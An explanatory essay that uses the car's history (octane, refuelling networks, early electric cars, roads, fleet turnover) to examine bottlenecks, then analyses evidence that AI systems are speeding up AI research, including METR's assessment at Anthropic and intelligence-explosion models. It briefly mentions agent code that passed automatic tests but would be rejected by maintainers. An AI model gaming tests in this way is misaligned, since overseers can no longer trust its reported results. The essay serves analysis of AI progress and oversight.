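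On a 30-minute trip across town, a driver might spend 20 minutes waiting at lights, sitting in queues and looking for a parking space, which leaves only 10 minutes that depend on the car's speed.

| Speed of the car | As before | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the trip in minutes | 30 | 25 | 22.5 | 21 | 20 |

No car can bring the trip below 20 minutes, just as a tool that speeds up part of a design process can't eliminate the rest. Suppose the car's speed grows hyperbolically, doubling after four years, again after two more, again after one more, and so on, until it becomes infinite in year 8. The trip gets shorter by a steady 1.25 minutes a year until then, and stops improving afterward. The car's speed easily passes the test of a rising percentage rate, but its passengers' travel time improves slowly and linearly. Halving the other 20 minutes,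 perhaps with better traffic lights and more parking, would save as much time as the infinitely fast car.

### Engines and petrol

Traffic reduces the benefit of a better car, and the wrong fuel can eliminate it. In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of air and fuel before a spark ignites it. At a compression ratio of 8, the mixture shrinks to an eighth of its volume. More compression turns more of the fuel's energy into motion. In the standard textbook model, which leaves out friction and heat loss, raising the ratio from 4.4 to 9.5 increases efficiency from 45% to 59%.

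Too much compression makes some of the mixture of fuel and air explode before the flame reaches it. This is called knock, and it can wreck an engine. *Knock* (Corrigan and Fontanesi, 2021) describes it as one of the main limits on the efficiency of petrol engines, as it was a hundred years ago. A fuel's octane number measures how well it resists knock. Manufacturers couldn't sell high-compression engines until drivers could buy high-octane petrol, and refineries had little reason to make such petrol until cars could use it.

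Yearly averages from the U.S. Department of Energy show how closely the two moved together until 1970.

| Period | Compression ratio of new cars and light trucks | Change per year | Octane of petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–1939 | 4.6 to 6.3 | +3.4% | 61 to 73 |
| 1939–1949 | 6.3 to 6.5 | +0.3% | 73 to 78 |
| 1949–1958 | 6.5 to 9.2 | +4.0% | 78 to 87 |
| 1958–1970 | 9.2 to 9.5 | +0.2% | 87 to 90 |
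| 1970–1973 | 9.5 to 8.1 | −5.1% | 90 to 90 |
| 1973–2015 | 8.1 to 10.5 | +0.6% | 90 to 88 |

*A Historical Analysis of the Co-evolution of Gasoline Octane Number* (Splitter, Pawlowski and Wagner, 2016) attributes the rise in octane to lead additives and better refining. Charles Kettering and Thomas Midgley, researchers at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped knock. The US Surgeon General had sales halted in May 1925 over fears of poisoning, but allowed them again within a year under an agreement with the manufacturer on how much lead to add. Refineries also improved the petrol itself. From the 1950s, a process that used platinum helped raise regular petrol from about 80 octane to 90 by 1970, with almost no change in its lead content.

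Car makers used the better fuel mainly for power. The average new car went from 127 horsepower in 1953 to 284 in 1969 at nearly the same weight, although manufacturers rated engines more generously then than now. They also set engines to burn more fuel for each unit of air, which added power but reduced fuel economy. Petrol was getting cheaper after inflation, so drivers paid about the same per mile as before.

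Clean-air law then changed what engines had to do. To meet the 1975 standards, manufacturers fitted catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust as it passes over a metal catalyst. Leaded petrol ruins the catalyst, partly because of chemicals that refineries added to stop lead from building up in the engine. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore required petrol stations to offer unleaded petrol by July 1974, a few months before the new cars went on sale. Unleaded petrol had a lower octane number, so engines needed lower compression, which also reduced one of the pollutants that early catalysts couldn't remove. Manufacturers cut compression by about 15% in three years and didn't return to the 1970 level until 2001.

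Compression rose by a quarter between 1980 and 2015, although the octane of petrol barely changed. Splitter and colleagues describe how, from the early 1980s, manufacturers fitted sensors that detect knock and computers that delay the spark when it occurs, so an engine could run closer to the limit without damage. A complement that isn't improving therefore doesn't always stop progress, because engineers may find a way to need less of it. In this case that took them a generation and relied mostly on electronics.

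Even fuel with unlimited octane wouldn't make engines much more efficient. Research from 1959 suggests that raising the compression ratio stops being worthwhile somewhere between 14 and 16, because friction and heat loss cancel out the gain. In the textbook model, going from 10.5 to 15 raises efficiency by only about 8%.

### Petrol before petrol stations

When Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, the United States had only a handful of petrol stations, but this did little harm. Melaina (2007), in *Turn of the century refueling*, found that drivers could already buy petrol almost everywhere, because oil companies had spent decades building a delivery network for lamp oil.

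Kerosene was sold as lamp oil, and in 1906 Standard Oil had 3,573 local depots, which typically sent horse-drawn wagons to customers within about 12 miles. Refineries also made about 7 million barrels of petrol in 1905, of which the 78,000 motor vehicles in the United States burned 600,000. Cleaners and factories bought most of the rest as a solvent, and some refineries poured surplus petrol into rivers. A newspaper article from 1900 recommended petrol cars because the fuel "may be bought at any country drug store".

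At first people bought petrol in cans, or a mechanic ladled it out of a barrel and poured it through a leather-lined funnel. Wealthier owners installed pumps at home. From about 1907, shops put pumps on the kerb, and a pump manufacturer's 1920 survey found one roughly every half mile along 600 miles of major roads. City governments then began to ban these pumps because the queues blocked traffic. Filling stations took over only in the 1920s, rising from about 15,000 in 1920 to more than 120,000 in 1929. Car ownership had taken off around 1910, before most of these stations existed.

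By 1939 there was one place to buy petrol for every 75 to 130 vehicles. In 2004 there was one station for about every 1,300 vehicles, and hardly anyone worried about finding fuel. Melaina concludes that a new fuel needs to be easy to find before cars that use it can sell in large numbers, but that the first suppliers can be of a different kind from the later ones. But petrol had an unusually easy start, because another industry had already paid for the depots and wagons.

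### Why electric cars lost the first time

Electric cars had no such head start. In 1900, petrol cars made up about 20% of US production, and electric and steam cars shared the rest, according to Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. Ten years later, petrol cars dominated the market. The usual explanation is that electric cars were worse and cost more.

In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, the economic historians Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) tested that explanation on more than 36,000 car models that US manufacturers produced between 1895 and 1942. Electric cars cost more, but mostly because they were luxury models. After adjusting for performance and other features, Taalbi and Nielsen found roughly equal prices. The ranges were also similar, and an electric car of the 1910s could travel about 90 miles on a charge.

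Anthropocene's *Q* (2021) reports that manufacturers who chose electric cars tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. Paved streets also helped, because heavy batteries made electric cars hard to drive on bad country roads. Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated a history in which the country reached its 1917 or 1922 level of electrification in 1902. Most manufacturers in the simulation chose electric cars, especially in large cities. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021) puts their possible market share at 68% to 79%.

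These figures are less certain than they look. The database lists the models on offer, not their sales, and the simulation applies relationships from the real 1900s to a hypothetical country. Charging a battery took hours, whereas a driver could refill a petrol car from a can anywhere. Taalbi himself says in ECD Online's *Why were early electric cars market failures?* that electric cars were slow and that petrol cars were better for touring. He thinks an earlier grid would most likely have led to a mixed system, with electric cars in cities and petrol cars elsewhere.

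Electricity eventually reached most of the country, helped by federal loans for rural power lines from 1936, but manufacturers didn't switch back to electric cars. By then they had factories equipped to make petrol engines, and garages everywhere knew how to repair them. This is lock-in, in which a technology persists because everything around it has adapted to it. Lock-in also affected research. Engineers spent the next eighty years improving the petrol car, and most of the progress in batteries came only with camcorders and phones.

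### Chargers, customers and thresholds

Any new fuel has a problem that petrol mostly avoided. Drivers won't buy the cars until they can refuel them, and nobody will build stations until there are drivers to use them.

Such a problem can produce a threshold. In a made-up town, each station needs 1,000 drivers to stay open. The number of drivers willing to use the fuel is 100 times the square of the number of stations, because every extra station makes the whole network more convenient. Ten stations attract 10,000 drivers, which is exactly enough to keep all ten open.

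| Stations at the start | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 12.1 | 14.6 | 21 | 46 | 211 |

With nine stations the fuel disappears, and with eleven it takes over. In the third row, growth also accelerates, from 10% in the first year to about 360% in the fifth, although the cars have not improved. In a real town, this growth would end when there were no new customers left.

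*Transition challenges for alternative fuel vehicle and transportation systems* (Struben and Sterman, 2008) reports a threshold of this kind in a much more detailed model, which focuses on familiarity. In the model, people consider a new type of car only after they have seen it advertised, heard about it or been driven in one, and they forget about it if they rarely come across it. Below a critical level of adoption, familiarity fades faster than new owners can spread it, and sales collapse when the marketing stops. If the model is right, governments may have to support a new kind of car for many years before its sales can sustain themselves.

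Norway provided that support, and electric cars now account for nearly all new car sales there. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (Delacrétaz, Lanz and van Dijk, 2021) examined chargers and electric-car sales in 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017. According to MIT CEEPR's summary, *Technology adoption and early network infrastructure provision*, the first chargers in a place had a lasting effect on sales that grew over time, while later ones added less and less. Opening a charging station in a new location also did more for sales than adding plugs to an existing one. Both results fit a threshold, since once the first few chargers remove the fear of being stranded, additional ones only shorten the queue.

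Electric cars now seem too well established worldwide to disappear. Woolgar, Hackett and Speelman (2025), in *How to steer EVs towards the road of ‘mass adoption’*, report that they make up more than a quarter of car sales. Nearly 60 million are on the road, up from 1.2 million a decade earlier, which is growth of about 48% a year. The International Energy Agency counted more than 5 million public charging points at the end of 2024, twice as many as in 2022. Cars and chargers have increased together, so the totals can't show which increase led to the other.

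Public charging is still a weak point. Woolgar and colleagues say that in the UK it can cost up to ten times as much as charging at home, which hurts people without a driveway. Prices and taxes can matter even more in the short run. In the United States, a federal tax credit of up to $7,500 ended in September 2025. Electric cars fell from about 10% of new car sales in the third quarter to about 6% in the fourth, according to the research firm Cox Automotive, although some buyers had rushed to beat the deadline. In New Zealand, the share fell from nearly 19% in December 2023 to about 4% the next month, even though the cars and chargers were just as good. Woolgar and colleagues partly blame a new road charge for electric cars, but the government also stopped subsidising purchases at the end of December.

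### Roads, traffic and speed limits

In 1904, when the US government first surveyed the country's rural roads, only about 7% of their length was surfaced, much of it with gravel. In 1919, an army convoy took 62 days to drive about 3,250 miles from Washington to San Francisco, or about 52 miles a day. Bigger engines wouldn't have helped much, because the vehicles sank into mud and broke through wooden bridges.

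On today's motorways, a driver who averages 60 miles an hour for ten hours a day can make the same journey in less than six days. This gain needed both better roads and better vehicles, because a truck from 1919 couldn't have kept up 60 miles an hour and a modern car would have got stuck in the same mud.

Once roads were good, the law and other drivers became the main limits on speed. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, the US government imposed a national limit of 55 miles an hour, which Congress didn't fully repeal until 1995. Since 1980, engineers have roughly halved the time the average new vehicle takes to reach 60 miles an hour. On an open road with steady acceleration, that saves a driver about four seconds each time they join a motorway.

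Commutes got longer even as the average engine became twice as powerful. The US Census Bureau put the average journey to work at 21.7 minutes in 1980 and 27.6 minutes in 2019. Some of the increase came from people moving farther from their jobs, perhaps because cars and roads made the longer trip bearable. These people may be better off in larger houses, so travel time alone may understate what they gained from cars.

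Building more roads doesn't reliably fix congestion. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, a 2011 paper by the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner, found that in US cities, ten per cent more motorway lanes lead to roughly ten per cent more driving, and traffic moves no faster than before. People benefit from the extra trips, but each driver still waits. Cars differ from technologies with a network effect, such as telephones, because beyond a certain point each extra car on the road makes the others less useful.

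### Petrol taxes paid for roads

For much of the twentieth century, however, more cars also meant better roads. In 1919 Oregon began taxing petrol at one cent a gallon to pay for road building. By 1929 every other state had followed, and together the states collected more than $400 million a year. In 1956 Congress raised the federal petrol tax to three cents, reserved the money for highways and authorised 41,000 miles of motorway, with the federal government paying 90% of the cost.

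Drivers bought petrol, the tax on it paid for roads, and better roads led more people to buy cars, which used more petrol. This feedback loop increased car use without directly improving car design. Engineers don't learn how to build a better gearbox from a new road, though the road does make a fast car more worthwhile, and car sales help to pay for research.

The loop didn't make car ownership grow at a rising rate. The number of motor vehicles in the United States rose from about 142,000 in 1907 to 9.2 million in 1920, or 38% a year, mostly before petrol taxes existed. In the 1920s, as the taxes spread from state to state, the number grew by 11% a year to nearly 27 million. By then many families that could afford a car already had one. Petrol taxes probably kept growth higher than it would otherwise have been, but the growth rate still fell, so the loop doesn't pass the first test.

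Better cars have since weakened the loop. The US federal gasoline tax has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993. At that rate, the driver of an average new vehicle from 1975 pays 1.4 cents a mile, while the driver of one from 2024, which goes about twice as far on a gallon, pays 0.7 cents. Drivers of electric cars pay no gasoline tax, but their cars wear out the road too. For that reason, New Zealand now charges electric cars for road use, some US states add yearly fees, and the UK plans a charge per mile from 2028. Woolgar and colleagues suggest spending such revenue on chargers, which would recreate the loop for electric cars.

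### Waiting for old cars to wear out

Manufacturers also can't improve most of the cars people drive, because they have already sold them. The average car or light truck on US roads was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility, a company that tracks vehicle registrations. A new feature usually starts on expensive models and takes years to reach the rest, so it takes longer than the life of one car to spread to most cars on the road.

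If every car lasts 15 years, and manufacturers take 15 years to extend a feature steadily from no new cars to all of them, the feature spreads like this.

| Years since introduction | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new cars with the feature | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of all cars with the feature | 6% | 22% | 50% | 78% | 94% | 100% |

The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by US insurers, has found that safety features typically take about three decades to reach nearly all registered vehicles. Mercedes-Benz introduced electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, in 1995. US law required it on all new cars from the 2012 model year, and owners have been scrapping older cars without it since then.

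Rules can speed up the changes that manufacturers control. US clean-air standards put catalysts on most new cars within one model year. But people went on driving older cars that ran on leaded petrol, and the country didn't completely phase out that fuel until 1996, about 22 years after unleaded petrol became widely available.

A fixed delay doesn't by itself reduce the rate of progress. If new cars get 3% better each year and the typical car on the road is seven years old, that car is about 19% worse than a new one, but the typical car still improves by 3% a year. The delay matters more when progress is fast. At 30% a year, a seven-year-old car would be 84% worse than a new one, so most drivers would miss most of what engineers had achieved. They would then have good reason to replace their cars sooner, as people did with early personal computers, which would shorten the delay somewhat.

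### Steps and plateaus

In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply, the historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for the part of a system that holds back the rest. He borrowed it from the military, where it means a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. Thomas Edison's early power stations could serve only customers within a mile or so, because low-voltage current needed thick, expensive copper cables to go any farther. Better light bulbs couldn't solve that problem, but alternating current did, since transformers could raise its voltage for the journey and lower it again at the other end. The next obstacle was the lack of a good motor for alternating current, and inventors turned to that.

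This helps to explain why compression ratios rose in steps. They climbed by 3.4% a year in the 1930s, stalled in the 1940s, climbed by 4% a year until 1958, and stalled again. Engineers can make quick progress right after an obstacle is removed, because other parts of the system are already good enough to support it. Progress slows when the next obstacle starts to matter. The Second World War explains much of the 1940s plateau, since US factories made almost no civilian cars for over three years. Fuel is a weaker explanation for the plateau after 1958, because octane kept rising. Manufacturers were finding other ways to add power, such as bigger engines.

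Neither the fast climb of the 1950s nor the plateau after it says much about how hard it was to design a better engine.

Complements also affect how fast one technology replaces another. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor argued this in *Innovation ecosystems and the pace of substitution* (2016), using ten technology changes between 1972 and 2009 in the machines that print patterns on chips. Replacement was fastest when the new machine could use existing complements and better complements could no longer improve the old one. It was slowest when the new machine had to wait for new complements and better complements kept improving the old one.

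Early electric cars were in that slowest position. They needed power lines that didn't exist yet, while petrol cars kept getting better, partly through electrical components. From 1912 Cadillac fitted Kettering's electric starter, so drivers no longer had to crank the engine by hand. Avoiding the crank had been one of the best reasons to buy an electric car.

Adner and Kapoor's argument also means that a long period of slow adoption is weak evidence that a technology is poor. If the technology lacks only one complement, it may spread very quickly once somebody supplies that complement. Electric cars had less than 1% of world sales a decade ago.

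### Could a better designer fix the roads too?

Cars don't design cars, which is the most obvious weakness in using them to argue about self-improvement. If doubling a car's speed saved an engineer five minutes on each commute, and she spent all ten minutes a day at her desk, she would add about 2% to an eight-hour day. That gain is too small to have accelerated car development. We can therefore learn very little from the car's history about what happens when a product does much of the work of designing its successor.

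The history of the car is much more useful as evidence of how better products lead to better results. More powerful engines didn't shorten commutes. Similarly, an AI system might get much better at designing AI while patients or commuters benefited only slowly, because hospitals and streets would take time to change.

A defender of rapid progress can reply that a capable enough designer would improve the complements as well. Doubling the car's speed and halving the waiting would cut the 30-minute trip to 15 minutes. A car that drops its passengers at the door and parks itself saves them the time of looking for a space. A good enough video call makes the trip unnecessary. Car makers have already got around one complement, fuel, by using knock sensors to raise compression without better petrol.

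The 20 minutes aren't fixed, as the reply says, but designing a better complement often takes less time than building it. Engineers already knew how to build motorways in 1956, and Congress expected the US network to take about thirteen years. Workers finished one of the last original stretches, through a canyon in Colorado, in 1992. Officials had to buy land, find extra money and settle disputes with people whose neighbourhoods were in the way. A more intelligent designer might have found cheaper routes or avoided some of the disputes, but workers would still have had to build the roads. A feedback loop that depended on road building would have what Ord calls a long generation time, and its growth rate could hardly rise much in a decade.

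A car company is also limited by what it doesn't control. It can redesign its engine, but it doesn't own the traffic lights and can't make millions of people scrap their cars. It needs governments, oil companies and customers to act too, and some of them may lose from the change. The reply is stronger when one organisation controls most of what it needs, or can buy more of it quickly, so for AI research its strength depends largely on the supply of chips, electricity and data.

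These delays vary in length. In 1915 the oil company Shell had a steel petrol station that workers could put up in a day. China opened its first motorway in 1988 and had about 118,000 miles of motorway by 2024. That is nearly three times the length of the original US network, which took the same number of years to build. Determined governments with enough money can build the things cars depend on much faster than the American record suggests, though even China needed decades.

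## AI systems that help develop AI

AI systems now write much of the code that companies use to build the next AI systems. This feedback loop is far more direct than any in the car industry, because cars don't design cars. In November 2026 an outside evaluator reported that this loop had probably begun to speed up progress at one leading company.

### From one model to the next

Companies train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as fixing a program or solving a maths problem, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Researchers first test ideas on small models, because a full-sized training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

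Existing models help with most of this work. They write the training code, run the small experiments and summarise the results. They also produce training data for their successors by writing practice problems and grading answers that a simple program can't check. A better model can write harder problems, which are more useful for training the model after it.

People still make many of the decisions. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents (models that work through long tasks using software tools) the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions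 rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic has since trained better models.

The loop also needs things that a model can't write, including chips, electricity and real-world data such as the outcome of a laboratory experiment or a customer's complaint about a bad answer.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published the results on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

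Anthropic gave the team test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the full list and METR's main conclusions. The central measurement is the growth of Anthropic's capability index, a single score that combines many tests.

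| Speed of progress compared with before October 2025 | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times | – |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |

METR's overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the judgement is correct, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year.

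Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

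Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. He also points to a gap between what Anthropic said in public and in private. Anthropic's public risk report, published in August, described a large speed-up from AI, but short of doubling the pace of research. In the confidential version that METR read, the company's central estimate was slightly under two times, and it conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

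The redactions make the result hard to evaluate, but METR had no obvious reason to want it. According to a German translation of the summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR thought beforehand that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns meant it should require a remarkable increase in other inputs. The team members still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

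### What a point on the index is worth

Anthropic's index is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI created to compare models that took different tests. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a test follows this curve:

share of correct answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets 50% of the answers right. A model 10 points above the difficulty gets 73%, and one 19 points above it gets 87%.

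On this curve, each gain of ten points multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by about 2.7. A steady gain in points therefore means exponential growth in that ratio, much as a steady gain in Elo points does for a chess program. Going from 10 to 19 points a year would raise the ratio's growth from about 170% a year to about 570%. So it makes sense to compare points per year for the first test, which is whether the percentage rate rises.

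But the distance between two models on the index depends on which tests it includes. If many of them test skills that companies have recently trained their models heavily on, recent models will be further apart. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions METR's own warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. For example, METR's *Notes* describes a study of recent AI agents' solutions to a well-known set of programming problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Counting such solutions as successes exaggerates how good the models are, but it exaggerates the rate of improvement only if they become more common over time. METR also found signs that the index has sometimes understated the growth in what models can do in practice.

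The estimated speed-up depends on the baseline as much as on the scale. If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19, their progress is 1.9 times as fast. If they actually used to gain 13.5, it is only 1.4 times as fast. METR also gets 1.4 with models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the speed-up look too large, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

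The pace of progress also changed during the earlier period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a change of pace in three of the four measures it examined, at around the time that reasoning models arrived. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and OpenAI released the first widely used one in September 2024. METR's comparison period begins six months before that, so it may mix slower and faster progress. The latest speed-up could be smaller if measured against 2025 alone.

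Epoch's fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The difference could be because models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused their training on. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. Still, the acceleration may be concentrated in the kinds of task that companies train for.

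The switch to reasoning models, like the switch to new sequencing machines in 2008, raised the pace, but a single new method can do that without any feedback. METR's figure compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate since, so it shows only a single change. To pass the first test, the rate would have to keep rising.

There is a hint that the speed-up has grown. The technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR got 1.9 after adding newer, unreleased models. Three of those models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But both figures lie well within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference could easily be noise. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise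 no change of pace.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that the acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in Anthropic's training compute (the computing power it uses to train models), which would be the most obvious outside cause. Training compute was still growing, which takes a lot of money, but growth at the old rate can't easily explain faster progress.

Money can also buy AI labour. If Anthropic runs twice as many agents because investors paid for twice as many chips, the extra research comes partly from outside the loop. If better software lets the same chips do twice as much research, the extra research comes from the loop itself. An estimate of AI's contribution has to separate these two cases before it can settle the second test.

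METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's staff report much bigger effects on their own work.

| Measure of AI's effect at Anthropic | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Average productivity that staff report with the best internal model | about 12 |
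| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2021–2024 | 8 |
| Growth of the capability index compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 |

The first figure comes from informal polls on the company's messaging system, and METR treats it as very weak evidence. People find it hard to guess how long a job would have taken without the tool, especially if they wouldn't otherwise have attempted it. A twelvefold gain for one person also means a smaller gain for the company, because researchers share chips and wait for the same training runs.

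The increase in code is easier to measure but harder to interpret. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that it implies coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. A simple version of the argument treats research output as a weighted product of code and everything else. If code has a weight of one third, eight times as much code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. With a weight of one fifth, output rises by only about 50%.

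When AI speeds up engineering, overall progress in AI may speed up much less. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is one part of the work, and faster engineers still have to wait for their experiments.

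The timing also fits poorly with the claim that AI caused the speed-up. Progress picked up in late 2025, when Anthropic's models were less capable and did less of the research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that people had made the advances in Mythos Preview without significant help from AI. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part at first. For AI to account for 80% of the acceleration a year later, those causes must have faded while AI's contribution grew. That could have happened, because a new training method may raise capability once and then add nothing to later growth. But it means we can't tell from the overall growth rate when AI's contribution began or how fast it has grown.

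AI also still works mainly as an assistant. METR found no highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic's record is therefore promising on the third test, but it doesn't prove that the field's own products caused the rise. METR saw internal data on how the work gets done, which nobody has for most earlier tools, but the part that would be most persuasive isn't public.

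### When would the loop sustain itself?

A feedback loop can speed up progress without causing runaway acceleration. The best-known attempts to estimate the strength of the loop in AI development all predate METR's assessment, so they relied on weaker evidence about what was happening inside AI companies.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagined AI systems that could do all the research needed to improve AI software, with the number of chips fixed. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. In terms of the growth equation, r is λ/(1−φ). Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, because the extra AI researchers then more than make up for the growing difficulty of the work.

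In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6. If no work is duplicated, values in that range lead to very different futures.

| r | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate each time software doubles | −65% | −16% | none | +12% | +65% |

After ten doublings, progress would be about three times as fast as at the start if r is 1.2, and less than a fifth as fast if r is 0.8. Estimates of past software progress aren't nearly precise enough to tell these two values apart.

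These estimates also come from years when both computing power and the number of researchers were growing. If chips and researchers matter equally, doubling the researchers alone raises research output by only 41%, and an r of 1.2 falls to 0.6. Better software lets the same chips run more experiments on small models, but some ideas fail only at full size, and the full-sized models keep getting bigger.

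Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues used a more general method in September 2026. They multiplied the elasticities of the steps in each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If 10% better software raises research effort by 5%, and 5% more effort makes software 4% better, the elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. The initial 10% improvement leads to another 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last. The product plays the same role as k, the number of new fissions per fission, in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor.

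Cunningham and his colleagues found that the loops weren't yet self-sustaining. METR's later finding of a doubling may seem to contradict this, but it doesn't. If outside effort grows at a steady rate n, and each 1% improvement in technology adds β% to research effort, the growth rate settles at

g = λn / (1 − φ − λβ)

When AI systems help develop AI, the feedback loop makes progress 1/(1 − p) times as fast as it would be without the loop, where p = λβ/(1−φ) is the product of the elasticities. The loop doubles the growth rate at p = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at p = 0.9. In both cases, progress doesn't accelerate once the growth rate has settled.

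In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam estimated that the AI feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to cause such an explosion. If strength means the product p, his estimate implies that p is between 0.1 and 0.2. One can also calculate p from METR's figures by assuming that 80% of the acceleration comes from AI and that growth has already settled.

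| METR's speed-up | Speed-up from AI alone | Product of elasticities, p | How much stronger the loop must get to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

Naam's estimate fits only the bottom of METR's range. It now looks too pessimistic because he wrote before METR published its results for the unreleased models. But growth may not have settled at a steady rate. After only one year, a temporary boost from extra research effort would look the same as a lasting one, so the true p could be lower than the table suggests.

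A different objection to Naam is that the loop should strengthen as AI takes over more of the research, because β would rise towards 1, the value for full automation. If r is 1.2, a p of 0.42 means β is now about 0.35, and full automation would raise p to 1.2, above the threshold. If r is 0.8, full automation would raise p only to 0.8. Progress would then be five times as fast as without AI, which could be extremely disruptive, but it wouldn't accelerate indefinitely.

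By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates the company's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. This is a bold extrapolation from a few months of ratings, which Anthropic made with the help of its own models. If Claude took over the easiest work first, the rest may take much longer. Even if automation were nearly complete, Chollet would expect growing difficulty to offset the gain, as he thinks it does in science.

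### The arguments about bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad argued against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He expects good ideas to get harder to find and thinks improvement will be limited by whichever part of the process improves most slowly. He also points out that in fields such as chess, exponentially more computing power has brought only roughly linear gains. That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because chess gains are linear only when measured in Elo points. His argument about the slowest part, which is the problem Amdahl's law describes, doesn't depend on how gains are measured.

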